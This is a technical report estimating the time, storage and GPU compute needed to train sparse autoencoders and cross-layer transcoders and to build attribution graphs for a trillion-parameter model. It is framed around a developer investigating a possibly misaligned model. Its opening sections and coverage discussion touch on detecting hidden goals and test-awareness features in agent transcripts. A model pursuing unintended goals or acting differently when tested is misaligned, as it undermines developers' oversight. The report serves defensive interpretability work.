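# Time and compute needed to apply interpretability tools to a frontier-scale model

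## What the tools do and what has to be timed

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Its main tools for language models, including sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs, break a model's internal activity into parts that people can name and test. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders on small language models. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to one of its commercial Claude models, and in 2025 it applied transcoders and attribution graphs to another.

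The speed of interpretability tools matters most when someone is waiting for the results. Suppose a developer has internal evidence that its newest model is misaligned, meaning the model pursues goals the developer did not intend, and pauses work on it for some weeks. The developer would want to know what the tools could show before work resumes.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and generates new tokens one at a time. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that an early word can affect what the model does at a later one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes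 each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Here, an activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer while processing one token.

A typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron.

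The tools rest on two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The second is that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of several thousand dimensions has vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles than it has dimensions. A model could keep a concept along each of them with little interference, provided that only a few are in use at once. If a model holds some of its knowledge in another form, the tools may miss it.

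### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, called the dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and often corresponds to a concept that people can name.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the version that they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized model. Let $x$ be an activation of $D$ numbers, scaled to a standard size, and let $F$ be the number of features. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

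$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i} \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{enc}_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity, together with a learned offset of its own:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

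Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_{i}\| \,\right]$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second penalizes activity, which makes the autoencoder sparse. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each token but worsens the reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by shrinking all the activities and lengthening all the directions to match.

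Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. The total number of features is a poor guide to how many working features a dictionary has, since about 65% of the 34 million were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

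An SAE describes what the model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features imitate the block's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) preferred CLTs because they give shorter explanations, although they take more compute to train for the same number of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT combined them all into features at the first layer. This is easier to read but may be wrong. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing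 each other in turn, which the CLT hides. If the original model works that way, the CLT's account is less faithful, meaning that it matches the model's actual mechanism less closely.

### From a dictionary to a tested explanation

Researchers replace a model's MLP blocks with transcoder features and use the resulting replacement model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output for one token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues drew one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

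Such a graph leaves two things unexplained by design. Error nodes represent whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, and they influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. The method also copies the attention patterns (which earlier positions the model draws on at each point) from the original model without explaining them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

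Ameisen and colleagues divide interpretability work into four steps: decomposing the model, describing the components, finding how they interact, and validating the result. A finer division is more useful for timing, because the compute and human labor required change as the work proceeds.

1. Record activations. The team runs a large body of text through the model and captures the numbers at the chosen layers.
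2. Train a dictionary on those activations, whether an SAE, a set of transcoders or a CLT.
3. Label and test features. People, or another language model, look at passages on which a feature is active, propose a name for it, and check the name against further passages.
4. Build attribution graphs for the prompts on which the model did something that needs explaining.
5. Read the graphs. Researchers cut away minor nodes, group features that play the same role and follow the main paths.
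6. Test the explanation on the original model by suppressing or strengthening features and comparing the effects with what the graph predicts.

The first two stages are done once for each snapshot, meaning the model's weights as saved at one point in training, while the last three are repeated for every new behaviour the team wants to explain. How long an investigation takes therefore depends heavily on what already exists when it starts. For some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, an outsider can go straight to the graphs. Anthropic (2025) released a public library that generates them, and a website lets visitors generate them for their own prompts. A developer with an unreleased model can skip the earlier work only if its own staff have already done it.

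### Cost, time, coverage and understanding

"How long would it take?" can refer to computing time or people's working time, and the answer also depends on how much of the model the person asking expects to be explained. These three things are easy to confuse.

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, here an Nvidia H100 unless the text names another. Ameisen and colleagues convert between the two by assuming that the processor runs at half its peak speed. Their estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a CLT on a model with 2 billion parameters then comes to roughly 210 GPU-hours, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour.

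GPU-hours determine calendar time only loosely. A job of 1,000 GPU-hours keeps a single processor busy for six weeks, but a thousand processors could finish it in an hour if the work divided perfectly, which it never quite does. The developer in the example cares about turnaround, the time from the decision to investigate to a tested explanation, and the processors may be idle for much of it. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits in a graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, two hundred such prompts would occupy one reader for fifteen 40-hour weeks. Extra processors would not shorten this reading time, but extra readers would, once they had practice.

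Coverage is the share of the model's computation that a tool captures, and a coverage figure means little unless the report states how it was measured. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT of 10 million features on their 18-layer research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When they ran the replacement model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound.

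The share of a model that anyone has understood can be small even where coverage is high. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even their successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Sometimes the missing step happens in a part of the model that the dictionary does not cover. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature marking the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention.

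Even a dictionary with clear gaps can support a solid finding about one behaviour. The largest CLT for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, but the Texas experiment still worked.

For a developer who suspects misalignment, the tools' incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for ruling out a harmful mechanism than for finding one. Investigators need to catch a mechanism only once and confirm it by intervention to show that it exists, so partial coverage may be enough. To show that the model contains no such mechanism, they would have to account for everything the tools leave out, including error nodes and attention. A few weeks of work could therefore plausibly turn up a reason to worry, but I would be much slower to accept a clean result as reassurance.

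### The example model

Most of these time and compute requirements depend on the model's size and shape, which the developers of closed frontier models do not publish. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of their plots for safety and competitive reasons. The worked estimates therefore use an example model with the dimensions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the figures below.

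| Dimension | Example model |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 |
| Activation width | 7,168 numbers |
| Experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | 384, plus 1 shared |
| Experts active per token | 8, plus the shared one |

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. The total count is much larger than the active count because the model is a mixture of experts. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Base*, confirms that in 60 of the 61 layers the MLP block consists of many small networks, called experts, and that each token passes through only a few of them. Processing a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, but the hardware still has to hold all one trillion parameters.

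An SAE on the residual stream processes 7,168 numbers per layer for each token, however many experts produced them. A transcoder is harder to train because it must imitate whichever combination of experts the model used. Recording the residual stream at one point in every layer produces 61 × 7,168, or 437,248, numbers per token.

Kimi K2 is no longer the largest model of its kind. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists its successor Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token and 93 layers. K3 also lets a layer read the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score, and the attribution graphs described above do not account for this route. The time and compute estimates for the example model are therefore probably low for the largest systems of late 2026, and outsiders cannot tell by how much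 for the closed ones.

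## Recording the model's activations

A dictionary has to be trained on activations from the model being studied. Two models trained separately can represent the same concept along unrelated directions, so features learned from one are generally useless in the other. Recording activations from a small model takes a few lines of code. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on a single GPU, so teams run it with an inference server, software that spreads the model over several GPUs and keeps them all in use.

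Inference servers are faster partly because they don't give access to the model's internals. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source server, does not let users read activations. A team has to modify the server or install a plug-in such as the one described in that paper.

### Reading finished text

An inference server processes existing text in prefill mode, many tokens at a time. In decoding mode it generates new text and must finish each token before starting the next, which leaves much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle.

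Recording needs only prefill, even for text that the model wrote itself, because a token's activations in these models do not depend on later tokens. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how reasoning models decide to use tools, first generated the reasoning with vLLM, then ran the finished text through the model once and collected activations at chosen points. Recording during generation is much slower. In the experiments for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), generation and recording together took several weeks to months, on three H100s for the larger models, and produced only about 3 TB of data.

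A developer can therefore recover the activations from a suspicious episode long after it happened, given the model snapshot that produced it and the complete text, including tool outputs and any reasoning hidden from the user. The recovered activations will not match the originals exactly if the software has changed. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, a common research library. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small difference could send a token to another expert. Recording with the server that produced the transcripts should avoid most of these discrepancies.

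### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a detailed public account of recording at this scale. The figures are the company's own. Its engineers recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2, using a modified copy of SGLang, another open-source inference server.

The model runs on eight GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, so at many points in a layer a single GPU has only a partial result. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the MLP block adds its output, because the GPUs have merged their results by then.

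The harder problem was moving the data off the GPU. If the model had to wait for every activation to reach the disk, it would spend most of its time waiting. The engineers split the transfer into steps that can each run at their own speed:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a reserved part of its own memory. This is fast, and the model carries on with the next layer.
2. The server adds a short record to a queue, noting where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to.
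3. A separate process thread picks up the record, waits until the copy is complete and moves the data to the machine's main memory.
4. Another thread compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Researchers later name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and they need the notes about tokens to find those passages. The passages are hard to trace because an inference server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks that it processes separately. The writing thread therefore has to split each batch back into its texts and label every piece with its source and position.

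With this system, one node of eight GPUs recorded 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire recorded 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which it compares to about half of English Wikipedia. This takes six hours on ten nodes, whereas a naive method on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The compressed data took up about 33 TB. These figures are consistent, since recording 3 billion tokens at 14,000 per second takes about 60 node-hours, and the uncompressed activations would take up 43 TB. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning, but its post does not include the SAE's reconstruction error.

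It also gives no speed for the same server without recording, so it is unclear how much the recording itself slows the server. *vLLM-Lens*, a paper by the developers of a similar tool, reports that recording one layer of OPT-30B, an older model with 30 billion parameters, made vLLM about 20% slower, though it was still about eight times as fast as Transformers. Recording more layers would presumably slow it further, and Ko and colleagues advise users to capture as few internal states as they can.

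### Storage and bandwidth for the example model

An SAE can be trained on activations from one layer, but a CLT needs them from every layer. Ameisen and colleagues used about 16 billion tokens to train their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows a simple calculation for the example model with the same number of tokens, assuming 2 bytes per number, no compression and Goodfire's reading speed.

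| Quantity | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Data per token | 14.3 kB | 874 kB |
| Data for 16 billion tokens | 229 TB | 14 PB |
| Data written per second by each node | 0.2 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Reading time | 320 node-hours | 320 node-hours, if the disks keep up |

Storing both the inputs and the outputs of the MLP blocks, as transcoders require, would double the data to about 28 PB.

The reading time is the same in both columns because the model does the same arithmetic however many layers the team saves. Ameisen and colleagues note that in their system, recording every layer takes no extra FLOP but multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers. Ten nodes could read the 16 billion tokens in 32 hours, but they would have to write 122 GB per second. If the storage accepted only 20 GB per second, the job would take eight days and the GPUs would be idle for most of it.

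Storage and network bandwidth are likely to limit a full recording well before arithmetic does. At two operations per active parameter, reading 16 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 580 GPU-hours at half of peak speed. The 320 node-hours in the table are about 2,540 GPU-hours, though the comparison is rough because Goodfire does not name its GPUs.

Google DeepMind has already stored more than this for smaller models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations. The follow-up, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), reports about 110 PB for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope* recorded three places in each layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and stored every number in 4 bytes. Recording the example model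 that way would take about 84 PB if the three places were equally wide. A large developer could plausibly find that much space, but an outside auditor would have more trouble.

A team could train the dictionary while the model runs and discard the activations instead of storing them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Discarding them makes sense if disk space is short or the team already knows the exact training settings. A team making its first attempt on a new model probably doesn't know those settings, and will want to train more than once on the same data.

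Researchers also have to shuffle stored activations, since neighbouring tokens resemble each other and an SAE can learn patterns that come only from their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes an early method in which every job read the whole dataset. Shuffling took hours at first and later days, and had become a major problem by the time the dataset reached 100 TB. The team replaced this method with one that splits the data into smaller and smaller piles until each fits in memory. The team estimates that four passes are enough for up to 100 PB, which would cover the example model, although every pass reads and writes all the data again.

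A less thorough shuffle may be enough. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only within groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would bring little improvement, but did not test this. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results.

### How much data is enough

The 16 billion tokens in these estimates come from one team's practice, and it may be possible to record far fewer. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated two numbers that earlier work had usually tied together: $U$, the number of different activations stored, and $N$, the number the SAE processes during training, counting repeats. They trained SAEs with 16,000 to 128,000 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each value of $N$, they varied $U$ from $N/128$, where each activation is used 128 times,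 to $N$, where none is repeated.

The share of variance that the SAE explained rose quickly as the number of different activations grew, then levelled off. Beyond that point, repeating old activations worked almost as well as recording new ones. At the largest training budget, 1.28 billion activations, an SAE with 16,000 features needed about 20 million different activations to come within 0.005 of the best result. This number doubled each time the number of features doubled, reaching 160 million for 128,000 features. Across all the settings tested, repeating activations reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

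They summarize the value of repeats with an effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

Here $R$ is the average number of times that training repeats an activation after its first use, and $R^*$ is a fitted constant. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeat is nearly as good as a new activation. When it is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. The explained variance (EV) for a dictionary of $D$ features is then

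$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where $E_\infty$ is the best value the fit allows and the other two terms are the losses from having too few features and too little data. Doubling the dictionary multiplies $R^*$ by about 0.69, so larger dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats.

The measured plateaus correspond to about 1,250 different activations per feature. At that ratio, a dictionary of one million features on one layer of the example model would need 1.25 billion tokens, or 18 TB of activations. A dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need over 40 billion tokens. A CLT spreads its features over the layers, so 30 million features would be about half a million per layer. If the ratio also held for a CLT, about 600 million tokens would be enough, and the recording would shrink from 14 PB to about 0.5 PB.

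I would not plan an investigation around that last number. Koriagin and colleagues did not test CLTs, their largest dictionary had 128,000 features, and they trained each SAE in the main experiment only once. They also found that their formula was less accurate for large dictionaries that were undertrained.

Explained variance is also an average, so rare features barely affect it. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability that the recording misses it is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that appears once in a billion tokens, a recording of 160 million tokens has an 85% chance of missing it, and repeating those tokens would not add it. A recording of 16 billion tokens would almost certainly contain the feature, but perhaps only about sixteen times, which may be too few for the SAE to learn it. A team looking for an unusual behaviour therefore cannot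 rely on the plateau to decide when to stop recording.

### Which text to record

Choosing the right text can catch a rare feature with less compute than recording more of everything. Early dictionaries mostly used ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues mixed such text with data from finetuning, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025, the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper) took user prompts from public collections, had each model write its own replies, and continued training the existing dictionaries on the resulting conversations.

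The evidence that worries a developer may well come from agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by calling tools. Researchers can apply an existing dictionary directly to agents' transcripts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used public SAEs for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to examine what the models represented just before each decision about a tool. But a dictionary can only show features it has learned, and it may fail on text unlike its training data. A concept such as "this task is a test" might be very rare in web pages but common in an agent's reasoning.

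Recording transcripts takes much less time and storage than recording a general corpus. If the developer has 10,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, the example model would process these 500 million tokens in about ten node-hours at Goodfire's speed. The activations would fill 7 TB for one layer or 440 TB for all 61. The actual time could be longer because attention takes more compute per token in long texts.

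Transcripts alone would make a poor training set. They repeat the same instructions and tool outputs many times, so 500 million tokens contain much less variety than one would expect from that many tokens. If every transcript showed the suspect behaviour, the team would also struggle to tell a feature for that behaviour from one for agent work in general. A better recording would cover a large body of ordinary text, the suspect transcripts, and a similar number of transcripts in which the model behaved normally.

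It is unclear how much agent text such a mixture needs. Koriagin and colleagues repeated their experiment with specialized text, and a dictionary of 32,000 features plateaued at 40 million activations for both web text and Python code, and at 80 million for mathematics. They did not try agent transcripts. The team should keep some of the suspect transcripts out of training to check whether the dictionary also reconstructs episodes it was not trained on.

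## Computing needed to train the dictionaries

The tools' compute requirements differ most at the training stage. By the arithmetic below, eight GPUs could train a modest SAE for one layer of the example model in less than a day. A CLT for the whole model would need about 2,500 times as much compute.

### The cost formula

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a neural network is

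$$C \approx 6PT$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens processed. On each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network computes its output, and in about four more operations when training works out how to adjust it.

Let $d$ be the width of the activations, $n$ the total number of features and $L$ the number of layers. An SAE feature has $d$ weights for reading the activation and another $d$ for its direction, so

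$$P_{\text{SAE}} = 2dn$$

A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, has the same number of parameters if $n$ counts the features of all layers together. A CLT feature also reads at one layer, but it has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. A feature at the first layer needs $L$ directions and a feature at the last layer needs one. With equal numbers of features at every layer the average is $(L+1)/2$, which gives

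$$P_{\text{CLT}} = dn\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

Ameisen and colleagues published two cost estimates that provide a check on this formula. Both are for CLTs on Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Features | Tokens | Formula | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, width 2,304) | 2 million | 1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 210 GPU-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, width 3,584) | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 3,844 GPU-hours |

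The formula's estimate is about 5% too high in both cases. Part of the excess is a backward step through the encoder's input, which the rule of thumb includes but is not needed for training. The second CLT takes 18 times as much compute to train as the first. More features and more data account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the larger model's extra width and depth.

### Estimates for the example model

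The next table applies the formulas to the example model, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The results are calculated rather than measured, based on H100s running at half of peak speed.

| Dictionary | Features | Tokens | Parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer | 1 million | 3 billion | 14 billion | 145 |
| SAE, one layer | 16 million | 40 billion | 229 billion | 31,000 |
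| Transcoders, one per layer | 30 million | 16 billion | 430 billion | 23,000 |
| CLT | 30 million | 16 billion | 6.9 trillion | 370,000 |
| CLT | 300 million | 128 billion | 69 trillion | 29 million |

The first row uses 3 billion tokens, the number Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking. The smaller CLT has the same number of features and training tokens as the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training it would take 37 hours on 10,000 GPUs or 15 days on 1,000. By the same rule, Moonshot AI used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about five times what the smaller CLT would need.

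Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features take one sixteenth as much compute to train. The training also divides into 61 separate jobs, one per layer, of about 375 GPU-hours each, so a team could start with the layers it cares about most, and a crash would lose the work on only one layer. A team with 61 eight-GPU machines could train them all in about two days.

Comparing CLTs with ordinary transcoders at an equal number of features is a little unfair to CLTs, which need fewer features for the same performance. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. But they used a small model with 18 layers, where a CLT feature takes about five times as much compute to train as a transcoder feature. At 61 layers it takes sixteen times as much, so their result may not hold.

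The last row of the table is for a much larger dictionary, with ten times the features and eight times the tokens. Training it would take 10,000 GPUs four months and use about 17 times the compute of pretraining the model. The number of tokens is uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly less than in proportion to the number of features, which they call a rough guess. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found slower growth when they trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-4. The tokens needed before an SAE stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so ten times the features would need only 4.5 times the tokens. Even at that rate, the large CLT would take 10,000 GPUs more than two months.

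Reusing stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did, would not reduce any of these figures, because training the dictionary on a repeated activation takes as much computing as training it on a new one.

### Memory and network traffic

Training a large CLT takes many GPUs just to hold it in memory. The usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At 4 bytes per number, each parameter and its averages take up 12 bytes. The CLT with 6.9 trillion parameters would therefore fill 83 TB, or the memory of more than 1,000 H100s with 80 GB each, not counting activations. A developer that can spare only 500 GPUs would have to reduce memory use before it could train this CLT, even if it could wait twice as long. At the same precision, the CLT with 300 million features would not fit on 10,000 GPUs.

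The GPUs also have to exchange a great deal of data. In the setup that Ameisen and colleagues describe, each GPU holds some of the features and training proceeds as follows:

1. Every GPU receives the same batch of activations.
2. Each one computes what its own features contribute to the reconstruction.
3. The GPUs add their contributions together over the network, so that each has the complete reconstruction.
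4. Each GPU compares the reconstruction with the true values and adjusts its own features.

The third step is the most demanding for a CLT because the reconstruction covers every layer. Each GPU does as much arithmetic as it would for ordinary transcoders but needs $L$ times the network bandwidth.

This limits the benefit of adding GPUs, as rough numbers for the example model show. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction is 7.2 GB at 2 bytes per number. To add up the contributions, each GPU must send about twice that much data, which takes 0.3 seconds at 50 GB per second. The arithmetic takes 0.7 seconds on 1,000 GPUs and 0.07 seconds on 10,000, but the exchange still takes 0.3 seconds, so the 10,000 GPUs would be idle most of the time. The 37-hour run would then take about a week. The team could instead divide the GPUs into ten groups, each training a full copy on its own batches,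 but the groups would have to keep exchanging their adjustments to 7 trillion parameters.

### The largest published dictionaries

The largest dictionaries that developers published in 2024 each covered a single layer. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Training a dictionary of the same size on the same amount of data from the example model would take 31,000 GPU-hours (second row of the table above).

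OpenAI's dictionary, the smaller of the two, probably had more working features, almost 15 million against about 12 million, because only 7% of its features were dead. To keep features alive, Gao and colleagues initially set each feature's reading weights equal to its direction and added a second loss that trains dead features to rebuild whatever the live ones have missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died. Dead features also use compute, so preventing them saves some.

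Google DeepMind has trained many smaller dictionaries. The first Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, and Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They report that the release used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the release used at least 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 35,000 GPU-hours at half of peak speed. This is somewhat more than the estimate for a full set of transcoders on the example model.

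For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. The release includes transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, with up to 262,000 features per layer, or about 16 million for the whole model. The largest SAEs, on selected layers, have about a million features each. Google DeepMind trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The example CLT alone would have almost 7 trillion parameters, compared with over 1 trillion in all of Gemma Scope 2.

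Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in 2025, is much larger than the open ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from ByteDance, released a CLT with 1.2 million features for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They write that the compute required kept them from training a larger CLT. Goodfire trained an SAE for a far larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, but doesn't say how many features the SAE has or how much compute its training took. Developers of closed models may have trained larger dictionaries than they have published.

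### Why real runs cost more

The half-of-peak assumption comes from Anthropic's estimates. Three teams have published speeds from actual training that allow a comparison.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s.

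Zhuo and colleagues used 128 GPUs for their timing tests. A training step on 8,192 tokens took 1.025 seconds with the usual way of dividing the work and 0.355 seconds after they optimized it. At those speeds, training each CLT on the 3.2 billion tokens they used would take 111 and 39 hours, respectively.

The third measurement comes from *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, in which chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with about a million features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B using a single H100. The test ran for 200 steps, at 4,096 tokens and 0.78 seconds per step. In the table, this measurement is scaled up to a billion tokens.

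| Run | GPU-hours by the formula | GPU-hours at the measured speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer of Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 53 | 3 |
| CLT, Llama 3.2 1B | 20 | 136 | 7 |
| CLT, Qwen3-8B-Base, before optimization | 1,000 | 14,200 | 14 |
| CLT, Qwen3-8B-Base, after optimization | 1,000 | 4,900 | 5 |

Some of the gap has specific causes. Zhuo and colleagues do not name their GPUs, which may be slower than H100s. They also use a second loss like the one used for GPT-4, which nearly doubles the arithmetic when the decoder processes every feature. The SAE run shared its GPU with Gemma and repeated some calculations to save memory. Still, none of these runs came close to half of peak speed. If the example CLT ran as inefficiently as the Llama CLT, it would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is ten days on 10,000 GPUs or more than three months on 1,000. A large developer with well-tuned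 software should do better, but a team writing its training code during an emergency might not.

The formula also leaves out discarded training runs. Earlier CLTs used the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a feature's activity to zero when it falls below that feature's learned threshold. With JumpReLU, a team cannot tell in advance how many features a given sparsity penalty will leave active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token and ended with 452. They write that finding the right penalty takes repeated training runs.

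Small trials can settle some of these choices. Training a CLT with a hundredth of the features on a hundredth of the tokens takes one ten-thousandth of the compute, or 37 GPU-hours for the example model. Gao and colleagues chose their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, by testing small SAEs and extrapolating. A setting that works at small scale may still fail at full size, and repeating the full run on 1,000 GPUs would take another 15 days.

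The example model's experts make the estimate more uncertain, because the formula doesn't include the number of experts. A transcoder imitating them may need many more features than an equally accurate one for an ordinary MLP block, and training compute would rise at least in proportion to the number of features.

### Skipping inactive features

Most of the arithmetic in these estimates is wasted. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a few hundred active features per token, out of up to 30 million. Ordinary training code also multiplies by the weights of all the inactive features, because GPUs handle large, regular multiplications efficiently. Sparse kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU, fetch only the weights of the active features.

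Skipping inactive features can save only a limited amount of the compute needed to train an SAE. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a training step into six main computations. Sparse kernels developed by Gao and colleagues speed up five of them. The sixth, the encoder's forward pass, can't skip inactive features because it calculates how active each feature is. If all six computations take about the same amount of compute, the saving is at most sixfold.

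Sparse kernels can save much more arithmetic in a CLT because the decoder is so large, holding 31 of every 32 parameters in the example CLT. Ameisen and colleagues had not built such kernels, but they calculated that these could in principle reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. That factor is about 30 for the example model, which would reduce 370,000 GPU-hours to about 12,000. Google DeepMind used sparse kernels for its multi-layer dictionaries, and the arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number.

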